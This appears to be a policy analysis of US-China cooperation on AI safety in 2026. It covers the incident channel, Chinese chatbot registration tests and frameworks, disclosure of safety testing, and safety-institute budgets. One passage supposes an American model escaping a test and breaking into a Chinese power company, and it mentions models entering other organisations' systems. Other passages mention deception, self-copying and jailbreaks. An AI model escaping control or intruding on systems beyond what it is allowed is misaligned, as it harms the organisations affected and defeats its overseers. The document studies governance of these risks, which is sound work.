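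Xi was in Washington that week for a state visit. Afterwards each government published its own account of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

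They also differed on what to call the subject. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both countries had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference is trivial in itself, but if the two governments describe even their shared vocabulary differently, they may find it hard to agree on what counts as a serious incident.

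If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, much as some had entered other organisations' systems that summer, officials in Beijing could easily mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick message through an incident channel could explain what had happened and help the company contain the damage. But by sending it, a government would admit an embarrassing failure and reveal something about what the model could do, so it may hesitate when the message is most needed.

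The public agreement does not deal with this difficulty. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the two countries needed to agree on which kinds of behaviour counted as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how soon and with what information. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report, and warned against leaving the mechanism as a verbal promise.

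That last demand goes beyond anything American officials have proposed in public. It came from a state-linked commentator rather than the government, so it is poor evidence of China's negotiating position. But it counts a little against the view that Chinese officials only ever mean censorship when they talk about AI *anquan*, because a system for reporting escaped models would do nothing to control speech.

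Most outside assessments were cautious. The Associated Press reported that the summit "produced no major breakthroughs" and that the Chinese statement was light on detail, in a story carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management might make the relationship more durable. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was less hopeful. She told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that because they see AI as a tool of competition, it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

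Kreps is right about joint restrictions on development, which could reduce each side's lead. A government gives up much less with an incident channel, which doesn't slow development and may never be used. Agreeing to create one is therefore weak evidence of how seriously either government takes frontier risk. Sending the first honest warning through it would be much stronger evidence.

### Shenzhen and after

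Washington set out the more detailed public agenda before the third meeting of the year. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports the speech and notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

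An American official's proposal to discuss pre-release testing with China is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the reversal, in which China cares more about such tests than the United States does. But the two sides may have meant different things by testing. A Chinese regulator's question bank and an NSA cyber benchmark are both pre-release tests, and exchanging notes on one would do little to improve the other.

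Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. He had said much the same in Washington. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel.

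Trump took a different line the same day. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that he told foreign leaders the "bad elements" of AI need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches, and judging by their public statements, the reversal looked as strong in Shenzhen as it had in 2025. But Xi's sentence contained no call for regulation in the United States and no announcement of any in China. A leader could want human control of AI and oppose robust regulation without contradicting himself, though the two positions might conflict once he had to explain how he would keep control.

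*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on basic safety measures. The Chinese account includes no such agreement, though Beijing usually publicises its work on AI safety, so the report is best left aside unless one of the governments confirms it.

There also appears to be no public record of the promised November session. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, was published on 24 November with a note that the next dialogue was due that month, but it reported no meeting. Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That leaves the September conversation, held as part of a trade round, as the only session on record.

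The lack of a public report is ambiguous, because officials might have met quietly in Shenzhen, where they were all gathered anyway, and governments often keep the use of crisis channels secret. The September session became public only because a commerce ministry spokesman mentioned it. Missing the date would also be a small failure by diplomatic standards. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the next Trump–Xi meeting is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The failure would matter more if that meeting also passed without a date or a list of reportable incidents.

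So far the record best fits two of the four views on the reversal. Safety in parallel predicted talks and shared information without a binding deal, and the sceptics predicted warm statements from China without commitments that required sacrifice. Those who see control as a lasting Chinese interest expected Washington to keep its distance, which was plausible in May but looks less so after Bessent's speech.

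Because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, it could also end for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Ng reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that new American restrictions on advanced chips caused friction just before Shenzhen. If a tariff dispute stopped all contact, the loss of the AI talks would reveal little about how either government views frontier risk. If Beijing suspended only the AI talks in protest at chip controls, that would suggest it values safety cooperation mainly as leverage. If Washington let the talks lapse while Beijing kept asking to schedule them, that would be evidence that the reversal was lasting.

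The clearest step towards closing the gap would be a published definition of a reportable incident, with a deadline for warning the other side and a named office in each capital. It would commit the United States to more than Trump's speeches suggest and give China a safety duty unrelated to censorship. It would still need to survive a change of American president in 2029, and the Geneva dialogue of 2024 did not survive the one in 2025.

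## Chinese binding rules and model testing

A statement by Xi that AI must always remain under human control does not bind Chinese developers until a regulator writes it into a rule. The signal is whether China requires developers to test models for frontier risks before release and blocks the release of any that fail.

As of early December 2026, no public Chinese rule requires a test for dangerous capabilities. The compulsory tests mainly concern content. Officials have described frontier risks in guidance every year since 2024 and have promised a comprehensive AI law, but they have not published its text.

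### How a chatbot gets registered

The generative AI measures of July 2023 took effect that August and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, this requirement applies to almost any general-purpose chatbot. The measures exempt organisations that build or use a model without offering it to the public.

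The detailed criteria come from the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260. It published them in February 2024 as *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* and later reissued them as a national standard. On the 2024 figures, the process runs as follows:

1. The developer screens its training data. It samples each source before collecting from it and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the finished collection, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
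2. From its bank of 2,000 or more questions on the standard's 31 risks, the developer puts at least 1,000 to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It checks what the model refuses to answer. The model must decline at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. Without the second limit, a developer could pass by training the model to refuse everything.
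4. The developer sends its assessment, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials there try the model themselves and forward the file to Beijing.
5. The national regulator registers the model or holds it back.

The measures are binding because regulators can order a provider that breaks them to fix the problem or suspend the service. The percentages are only in a recommended standard, but officials rely on it when they decide on registration, so a developer that wants to launch can't treat it as optional.

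The Cyberspace Administration had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025 and added 48 services in March 2026 alone, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). Few of these are frontier models. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* found three models from China Mobile on the registry, five from China Telecom and seven from the computing group Inspur, along with entries from universities and state media, many of them for narrow uses. The size of the registry therefore indicates how widely regulators supervise ordinary services, but gives little indication of how closely they examine the most capable models.

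### What the tests measure

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion or separatism, and nine concern discrimination. Five concern commercial misconduct, seven concern other people's rights, including privacy, and two concern unreliable answers in services where errors are especially harmful, such as medical advice. The first group includes terrorism and violence, so a tester could include a question about making a bomb. But the rules don't require anyone to test whether the model could help a trained biologist produce a dangerous virus.

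The pass mark also works better for controlling content than for preventing catastrophes. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. If ten of the questions concerned weapons, and the model gave dangerous help on all ten but answered everything else properly, it would score 99%. An average is a reasonable way to judge a chatbot's politics or manners, because a single bad answer does limited harm, but one complete answer about making a biological weapon might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

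Acceptable answers also reveal little about what a model can do. A model that refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it. Frontier-risk testers therefore try to elicit such abilities, for instance by giving the model tools and many attempts, or by testing a version without its usual refusals. The difference between refusing and being unable matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing.

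The 2024 document told developers to pay attention to long-term risks and mentioned models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malicious software, or help to make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test questions or pass mark for any of these dangers. This may reflect a lack of interest, or it may be because few people anywhere had reliable tests for such abilities in early 2024 and the Cyberspace Administration's expertise is in online speech.

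Registration also depends on who can use a service rather than on what the model can do. A company could run an extremely capable model inside its own laboratory for months without registering it, even though the model could escape its operators' control there as easily as anywhere else.

### Guidance, standards and a promised law

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and these frameworks address frontier risk far more directly than the registration tests do. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. The risks listed in version 1.0 included malicious users gaining knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons and, at the extreme, AI developing self-awareness beyond human control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, was more practical,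 with over 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, including ways to restore an earlier version of a model. It also recommended kill switches.

Officials released version 3.0 of the framework in Jinan on 14 September 2026. It pays more attention to AI agents and to embodied AI, meaning systems such as robots that act in the physical world, and calls for better safety management of open-source AI. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators may follow it when they supervise products. Chinese companies therefore have good reason to follow it, even though no court could fine them for ignoring it.

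Chinese regulators sometimes turn this guidance into law, and they can do it quickly. Version 1.0 also recommended labels for AI-generated content. Regulators published draft labelling rules within days, adopted them in March 2025 and began enforcing them that September. The same 2024 document warned about weapons and human control, but more than two years later none of those warnings has led to a compulsory test. Some of the delay is because labels are much easier to design and check than a test of a model's biological knowledge. But the contrast still supports the sceptics, because the Chinese authorities were already worried about false and unlabelled content.

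The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has more legal weight but less substance. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives officials a statutory basis for later rules, but it does not require developers to test anything. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are closer to the subject of loss of control, because agents are the systems most likely to act in ways nobody intended, but the guidelines are not binding.

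Ministries and institutes are also producing many technical standards. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Yan, 2026) attributes that figure to an industry ministry official speaking in August. The number is weak evidence of attention to frontier risk, as the ministry's own safety benchmark shows. On 13 July a research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts to help build the benchmark, with applications due the next day. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the registration standard, so the ministry has probably borrowed the Cyberspace Administration's list. The benchmark does include "jailbreaks", prompts that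 get round a model's safeguards. Resistance to jailbreaks would make weapons advice harder to extract, but testers would still be checking the safeguards rather than what the model knows about weapons.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, has run its own safety evaluations since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* highlights tests of coding models, AI smartphones, automated security agents and how far AI can write code autonomously. Autonomous coding is relevant to cyberattacks and loss of control. None of the highlighted tests concerns biological weapons.

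In July 2026 TC260 also released a draft national standard for classifying and grading the risks of AI applications. Developers and operators would consider an application's setting, task, capability and autonomy, then combine the probability and severity of harm into one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". The strictest applicable level would decide the overall grade. According to China Briefing, an appendix lists five domains of risk, a scope much broader than censorship: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

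The draft grades applications, however, and frontier risk usually comes from the model. If one model answered shoppers' questions in one product and controlled machinery in another, the two products would rightly receive different grades, but neither grade would cover someone who downloads the model to plan a cyberattack. A high grade would also need consequences, such as a ban on release, to stop anyone. The draft's timetable is unclear too. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and remarks on how long that is. The same date in 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication, an ordinary length for a Chinese consultation, so the year may be a mistake.

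China's most ambitious plan, for a basic, comprehensive AI law, is also the vaguest. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state's economic planning commission, spoke about AI legislation at a press conference on 3 November 2026. Caixin reported that China would speed up work on the law and still had no unified national law on AI. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary that draws on Bloomberg's report, Wang described planned laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with ethical guidance and safety standards covering systems from development to deployment. Officials would review the rules regularly and replace outdated ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would probably have to comply.

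AiSeek repeats a description of the plan as one of the most comprehensive efforts to deal with AI escaping human control. That is a strong claim for an announcement without a text or a date, and none of the items attributed to Wang mentions loss of control. Standards for the development stage would still be a real advance if compulsory, because they could cover models that the public never uses.

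Toyo Keizai Online's *AIは仕事を奪う？* (2026), which carries a Caixin report, describes growing concern inside the Chinese government about AI's effects on society and the economy, especially jobs. The commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, had already promised to speed up the AI law when he presented economic results for the first half of the year. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委* reports that he spoke in the same passage about AI's impact on economic activity, employment and incomes. A law that grew out of those concerns might protect displaced workers without covering dangerous capabilities.

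The November promise followed others earlier in the year. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) said in early July that China intended to accelerate AI legislation. Its *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the state security minister called in September for a system to control AI risks. Repeated promises to move faster are weak evidence as long as no draft has appeared.

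| Measure | Legal force | Does it reach frontier risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding, with power to suspend a service | Hardly: the tests mainly cover content |
| Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | None | Yes, as a list of dangers |
| Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | None | Yes, with recommended safeguards such as kill switches |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments, January 2026 | Law, but the AI article sets tasks for the state | Only through general words on risk monitoring |
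| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Close to loss of control in subject, without a binding test |
| Industry ministry's safety benchmark, July 2026 | None, and still being built | Slightly, through jailbreak tests |
| Draft standard on application risks, July 2026 | Draft | Partly: autonomy and physical harm can raise an application's grade |
| Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | None, though regulators may follow it | Yes, especially for agents and robots |
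| AI law and life-cycle standards, announced November 2026 | No text yet | Unknown |

Neither of China's two legally binding measures includes a test for dangerous capabilities, and the frameworks that describe those capabilities are not binding. As of December 2026, China's official thinking on frontier risk is therefore ahead of its law.

### Turning the gate on dangerous capabilities

The gap could close faster in China than almost anywhere else. Compliance Week's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) states the optimistic case in its title. Without a vote in the legislature, TC260 could add questions on hacking or biology to its standard, and the Cyberspace Administration could ask for the results in every registration file.

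Officials may not need a written rule to stop a release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that developers talk regularly and informally with regulators. A company with an unusually dangerous model would probably tell them about it and wait for informal approval, since a hasty release might lead them to crack down on the whole firm. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is certain that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing model weights, "whether through legal or other means".

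However, nobody has publicly used the gate in this way. According to the same ChinaTalk article, the government does not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 after Mythos had alarmed Washington, and Moonshot released the powerful Kimi K3, both apparently without close scrutiny. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts warned on 8 July that regulation might soon change. No such change had become public by early December.

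Webster argues that since Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, officials did not see their open distribution as an unacceptable risk. That implies officials made some kind of decision, whereas ChinaTalk's account suggests they may never have looked. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the releases alone. The difference matters because a government that examined these three models and found them tolerable might well stop a fourth, while one that examined none would have no way of knowing when to step in.

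Adapting the registration tests to check for dangerous capabilities would also take more than a new list of questions. The tests apply to services, but people can run models with published weights on their own machines. Webster notes that Chinese rules are unusually well developed for services hosted inside the country, above all in political censorship and monitoring. Specialists would be needed to judge whether an answer about a pathogen was truly useful to an attacker. A bank of good questions about weapons, with reference answers, would also be dangerous if it leaked, unlike a bank of political questions.

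ChinaTalk's writers imagined three futures for a fictional Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos. In the first, the developer releases it freely. In the second, ministries and trusted companies get it before the public, much as Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos. In the third, the state keeps the full version for itself. Three of the writers put the chance of free release at 20%, 45% and 35%, so each thought some restriction was more likely than not. A fourth thought state secrecy was the most likely outcome, at 45%. These are guesses by people who follow Chinese AI closely, and the spread between them suggests that outsiders know very little.

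The scenarios also suggest two ways to misread the signal. If officials quietly made developers fix or withhold dangerous models, frontier risk would fall but nothing would appear in the public record. If they took over a model and restricted access to it so they could use its hacking skills against other countries, observers abroad might mistake the restriction for caution. It therefore matters whether the developer had to make the model safer or only keep it from foreigners.

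The argument about the gate is convincing about how quickly Beijing could act once it wanted to. It is a poor guide to whether Beijing will want to, because the gate has existed since August 2023 and regulators have had Mythos as a warning since the spring of 2026. Adding a few questions on hacking to an existing test would also take China little effort, so the addition alone would be weaker evidence of its priorities than a wholly new testing law would be of America's.

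### What developers publish

Developers might still run frontier tests even if public rules do not require them. The count of 857 releases that Thorbecke cites comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the details from Reuters.

The releases came from nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. For each release, the researchers looked for a published safety result they could match to that specific model. They found one for 31 releases (3.6%), but only nine of those releases had a result available at or before launch.

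| Published safety information | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matching result, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Matching result, but not available by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no matching result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 1.1% matters most for pre-release testing. A test result that arrives after launch can still help users choose between models, but if the model's weights are open, it comes too late to prevent anything because people will already have copies.

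SemiAnalysis could not count private tests, which matters especially in China because developers there have to test registered chatbots and send the results to the regulator without publishing them. Many of the 813 silent releases must therefore have gone through some kind of safety test, so the 3.6% figure measures how much the public can check, not the share of models that Chinese companies test. But the law requires only the content tests, which give no reassurance about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

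The denominator makes the companies' record look somewhat worse than it is, because a count that starts in 2021 includes models too weak to pose any frontier risk, and 857 releases from nine companies must include a great many minor variants. The numerator may make the record look better than it is, since a published safety result need not concern frontier risk. A more useful figure would cover only each company's most capable model since the start of 2025 and count only tests for dangerous capabilities that the company published by launch day. A steady rise in that figure would suggest that practice was changing ahead of the law, though testing would still depend on the companies' goodwill.

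### What would count as a binding frontier rule

Chinese officials will probably announce several more measures with *anquan* in the title, so it helps to decide in advance which ones would matter. A binding rule on frontier risk should have the first three features in the table below. The last feature is evidence that officials apply the rule.

| Feature | What it would look like | Position in December 2026 |
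|---|---|---|
| A capability trigger | The rule covers any model above a stated level of ability, for example at finding software flaws, whoever uses it | Registration depends on a service's influence on the public |
| A named tester | A specific body has the right to examine the model before release | Officials check content, and no public rule names a tester for dangerous capabilities |
| Power to stop release | A regulator can delay or forbid the launch, including the publication of weights | Regulators can hold back a public service in China, but no published procedure covers weights |
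| A recorded refusal | A developer has to withhold or change a model because of a dangerous ability | No public case |

A trigger based on computing power, like the one in America's FRONTIER Act, would be cruder than a direct measure of ability but still acceptable. The tester doesn't have to be a government laboratory, as long as the developer can't choose it. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has relevant tests, and a rule giving it the right to examine other companies' models would meet this requirement immediately. CnAISDA could not be the tester in its present form.

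A rule with only some of these features would still be useful. One with a capability trigger and a tester but no power to stop a release would be roughly a compulsory version of Trump's June order on cyber testing. One with the power to stop a release but no capability trigger would be close to what the Cyberspace Administration has now, and officials could keep using that power to control speech. A rule that covered only cyberattacks would be real progress on one frontier risk and would resemble the American pattern.

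The refusal is the hardest feature to get and the most informative, because officials would be holding back a Chinese company over a danger unrelated to politics. Moonshot's decision to reduce the hacking ability of its newest model doesn't count, because no regulator is known to have required it. Chinese regulators seldom explain why they have held up a model, so the first sign might come from the company. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, where they have to disclose news that could move their share prices, and an order to shelve a flagship model would surely move them. A leak to the press would be weaker evidence, but still useful if it identified the capability behind the refusal.

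### Where such a rule would first appear

A frontier rule could come from the legislature or a regulator, and the regulator is faster. The Cyberspace Administration can post draft measures for comment at any time, and the generative AI measures took about three months from first draft to final version. TC260 can revise the registration standard on its own timetable, so a new group of risks in that standard may be the earliest sign, though few people outside the industry would notice it.

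A national law would go through the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which usually meets late in every second month. Its list of planned laws normally comes out in the spring, after the full congress meets in March. The comprehensive AI law could next appear in the 2027 plan. That would be encouraging but weak evidence, because the State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law in its own plans for 2023 and 2024, and no draft reached the Standing Committee.

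The text the committee publishes after a first reading would be much better evidence. The public then usually has at least 30 days to comment, and most bills have three readings before a vote. If the first reading were in April 2027 and the committee took up the bill at every meeting, it could pass in August, though a law this broad would probably take longer. An amendment can move faster. The committee first read the changes to the Cybersecurity Law in September 2025 and adopted them the following month, though the Cyberspace Administration had spent years circulating drafts.

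Chinese laws often state a duty in general terms and leave the details to regulators. The AI law might require developers of high-risk models to assess them for safety without specifying whether they must test for help with making viruses or for political content. The implementing measures would settle that, perhaps a year later. Until then, the most revealing clause would be the one naming the agency that writes those measures. The Cyberspace Administration has experience with testing but is preoccupied with content, while the economic planners would be more likely to worry about delay.

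## Money, staff and powers of the safety institutes

Whichever agency writes the detailed rules under a Chinese AI law, running the tests will take specialists, computing power and money. In most countries, the government-backed safety institutes are the obvious candidates to do it. A government that gives its institute more money, more staff and earlier access to new models year after year probably takes frontier risk seriously.

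As of early December 2026, the American institute has about $10 million a year and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its findings. Britain's institute has roughly eight times as much money. China's CnAISDA has no known budget of its own.

Budgets are a better signal than speeches because money spent on testing can't be spent on anything else, and because governments must renew the funding every year. If an institute kept its funding through a recession or a change of government, that would be fairly direct evidence of a lasting commitment.

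### Three names for one American center

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute looked close to collapse. Fortune (2025) described reports that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the institute. Axios (2025) reported that the institute was one of the targets. It survived, and that June it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. A House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

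The center made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and they outlasted its changes of name. Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers whose models the center had agreements to test before release to five, up from two under Biden. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older agreements were continuing on renegotiated terms that reflect Trump's AI Action Plan. Testing agreements therefore expanded even though the institute's new name in 2025 suggested a retreat. But participation is voluntary, the May announcement did not include Meta, and the center cannot stop a release.

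In June, soon after the center gained this access, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Trump's order on voluntary cyber testing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The reports had not resumed by 8 November, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

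In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) argued for openness in a way that might appeal to Republicans. It said that published findings help other researchers, and that the center had publicly shown how leading Chinese models compare with American ones. An unpublished evaluation can still help the NSA or the developer, but Congress and foreign governments can't check it.

The center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

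Critics told the AP they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both groups could be right. A published report that embarrassed a major American developer would be the strongest evidence against the critics' fear.

### What the White House asked for

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for the center, a ceiling rather than a guaranteed amount, in wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the center's existing budget slightly higher, at $11 million. It gives no 2025 figure for the center alone. All of NIST's AI work received $51.0 million in 2025 and $56.0 million in 2026. NIST had 81 AI positions in 2025 and 93 in 2026, but it does not say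 how many belonged to the center.

In 2025, the year of the threatened firings, NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million budgeted for AI. It planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, more than that year's budget, so most of the uncommitted money seems to have carried over.

The White House asked Congress to raise the center's 2027 budget to $27 million and add 34 positions. Gates and Szakal (2026) put the total at $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Either figure would be a large increase at a time when the administration wanted to cut NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although about two-thirds of that cut came from ending one-off projects that Congress had added. AI was the only NIST programme for which the administration sought an increase beyond inflation. Kratsios had told a House hearing in January that the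 center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

This request is some of the best evidence that the White House values frontier testing. It also makes the order to stop publishing look more like a wish to control the results than hostility to testing.

About $11 million of the requested increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". Loss of control does not appear in the request. A test of whether a model respects American values would be more like a Chinese regulator's content test than a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Some of a larger "safety" budget could therefore serve political aims in Washington as well as in Beijing.

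The planned hiring is more reassuring. Of the 34 new positions, five are for scientists who evaluate AI and two are for specialists in cyberattacks, but only one is for a standards designer. The scientists and engineers would earn about $144,000 to $169,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay, so the center might struggle to fill the positions even if Congress funded them.

### When a bigger budget buys less

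NIST's submission also sets targets for how many reports on frontier models the center would publish, with and without the increase. The cost per report below is the center's whole budget divided by the target, assuming the budget stays flat after 2027.

| Year and budget | Center's budget | Reports to publish | Budget per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, without the increase | $11 million | 4 | $2.75 million |
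| 2027, with the increase | $27 million | 8 | $3.4 million |
| 2029, without the increase | $11 million | 5 | $2.2 million |
| 2029, with the increase | $27 million | 12 | $2.25 million |

The budget (first row) grows by 145%, but the budget per report (last row) falls by 18% because the center has to write three times as many reports. That need not make the reports worse, since the center could reuse its tests and software, and it also does work that never appears in a report. But less money per model would be a problem if newer models take longer to test. A model that works as an agent for hours needs a more elaborate test than one that answers questions.

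A small budget increase can also be a cut after inflation. NIST calculated that its AI programme, which had $56.0 million in 2026, would need $56.9 million in 2027 to keep doing the same work. If Congress gave it $56.5 million, its budget would rise by $500,000 but be about $400,000 less than it needed.

The targets count only published reports. If the pause on publication continues, the center could receive all $27 million, test more models than ever and still publish nothing. The targets would then measure the White House's secrecy more than the amount of testing.

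Spending can also move to an agency that does not publish its budget, such as the NSA. If the NSA took over the center's cyber testing, the center's budget might shrink while American testing grew.

### Britain, Europe and India

The AP's comparison implies that the UK AI Security Institute has about $80 million a year, though Britain has far fewer frontier developers than the United States. Britain therefore seems to have retreated from AI safety more in its language than in its spending, but a single year's figure can't show whether the budget is rising or falling. Britain also has less to lose commercially from strict tests, because most of the companies they might delay are American.

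*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that the British and American institutes test models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities. Both also do research, for example on "safety cases", which are structured arguments from developers that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The British institute provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026.

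The European Union's AI Office is less well known for testing but has much stronger legal powers. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act, which lets it demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and seek fines. Developers do not need its approval to release a model, though. India's institute, like those of Canada and France, is a coalition of existing organisations, so most of the relevant spending is likely to be in its members' budgets.

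| Body | Money | Legal basis | Access to models before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | About $10 million in 2026, with $27 million requested for 2027 | No law of its own | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million a year, on the AP's comparison | Set up without an act of Parliament | Depends on developers' cooperation |
| AI Office (EU) | Part of the European Commission's budget | The AI Act | Can demand information and evaluate models, but does not approve releases |
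| India's institute | Spread among its members | No law of its own | No general legal right |
| CnAISDA (China) | None of its own when last reported, in 2025 | Unclear relationship with the government | None known, though some members test models |

The AI Office has the most legal power, though Britain's institute has the best-known tests. A budget increase means more when it comes with access to models, because doubling the British institute's budget would not by itself give it the right to see a model that a developer wanted to keep private. The AI Office could have that right but too few specialists to use it well.

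### Where China's testing money goes

CnAISDA is better described as a "network", the word used in its Chinese name, than as an "association". Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the telecoms academy CAICT. Tsinghua is the hub, and CnAISDA's listed address and phone number are there. CnAISDA's best-known leaders are the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet.

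Unlike the other members of China's AI safety network, the China Center for Information Industry Development, an institute under the industry ministry, had little previous connection to AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or represent development interests against safety interests. If the second suggestion is right, the priorities that limit Chinese safety policy are also present inside the network.

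The network structure let Beijing give several rival institutions a role without choosing among them. In 2025 CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own, and AI Frontiers reported that it also had no website in Chinese, though an official of the state planning commission had confirmed that the government backed it. Its founding document called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, but CnAISDA had no way to measure whether a model had crossed one.

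CnAISDA has changed little since its launch, as far as outsiders can tell. Chinese companies renewed their safety pledges under its name in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but nobody seems to have reported that it has gained staff, a budget or the power to inspect models.

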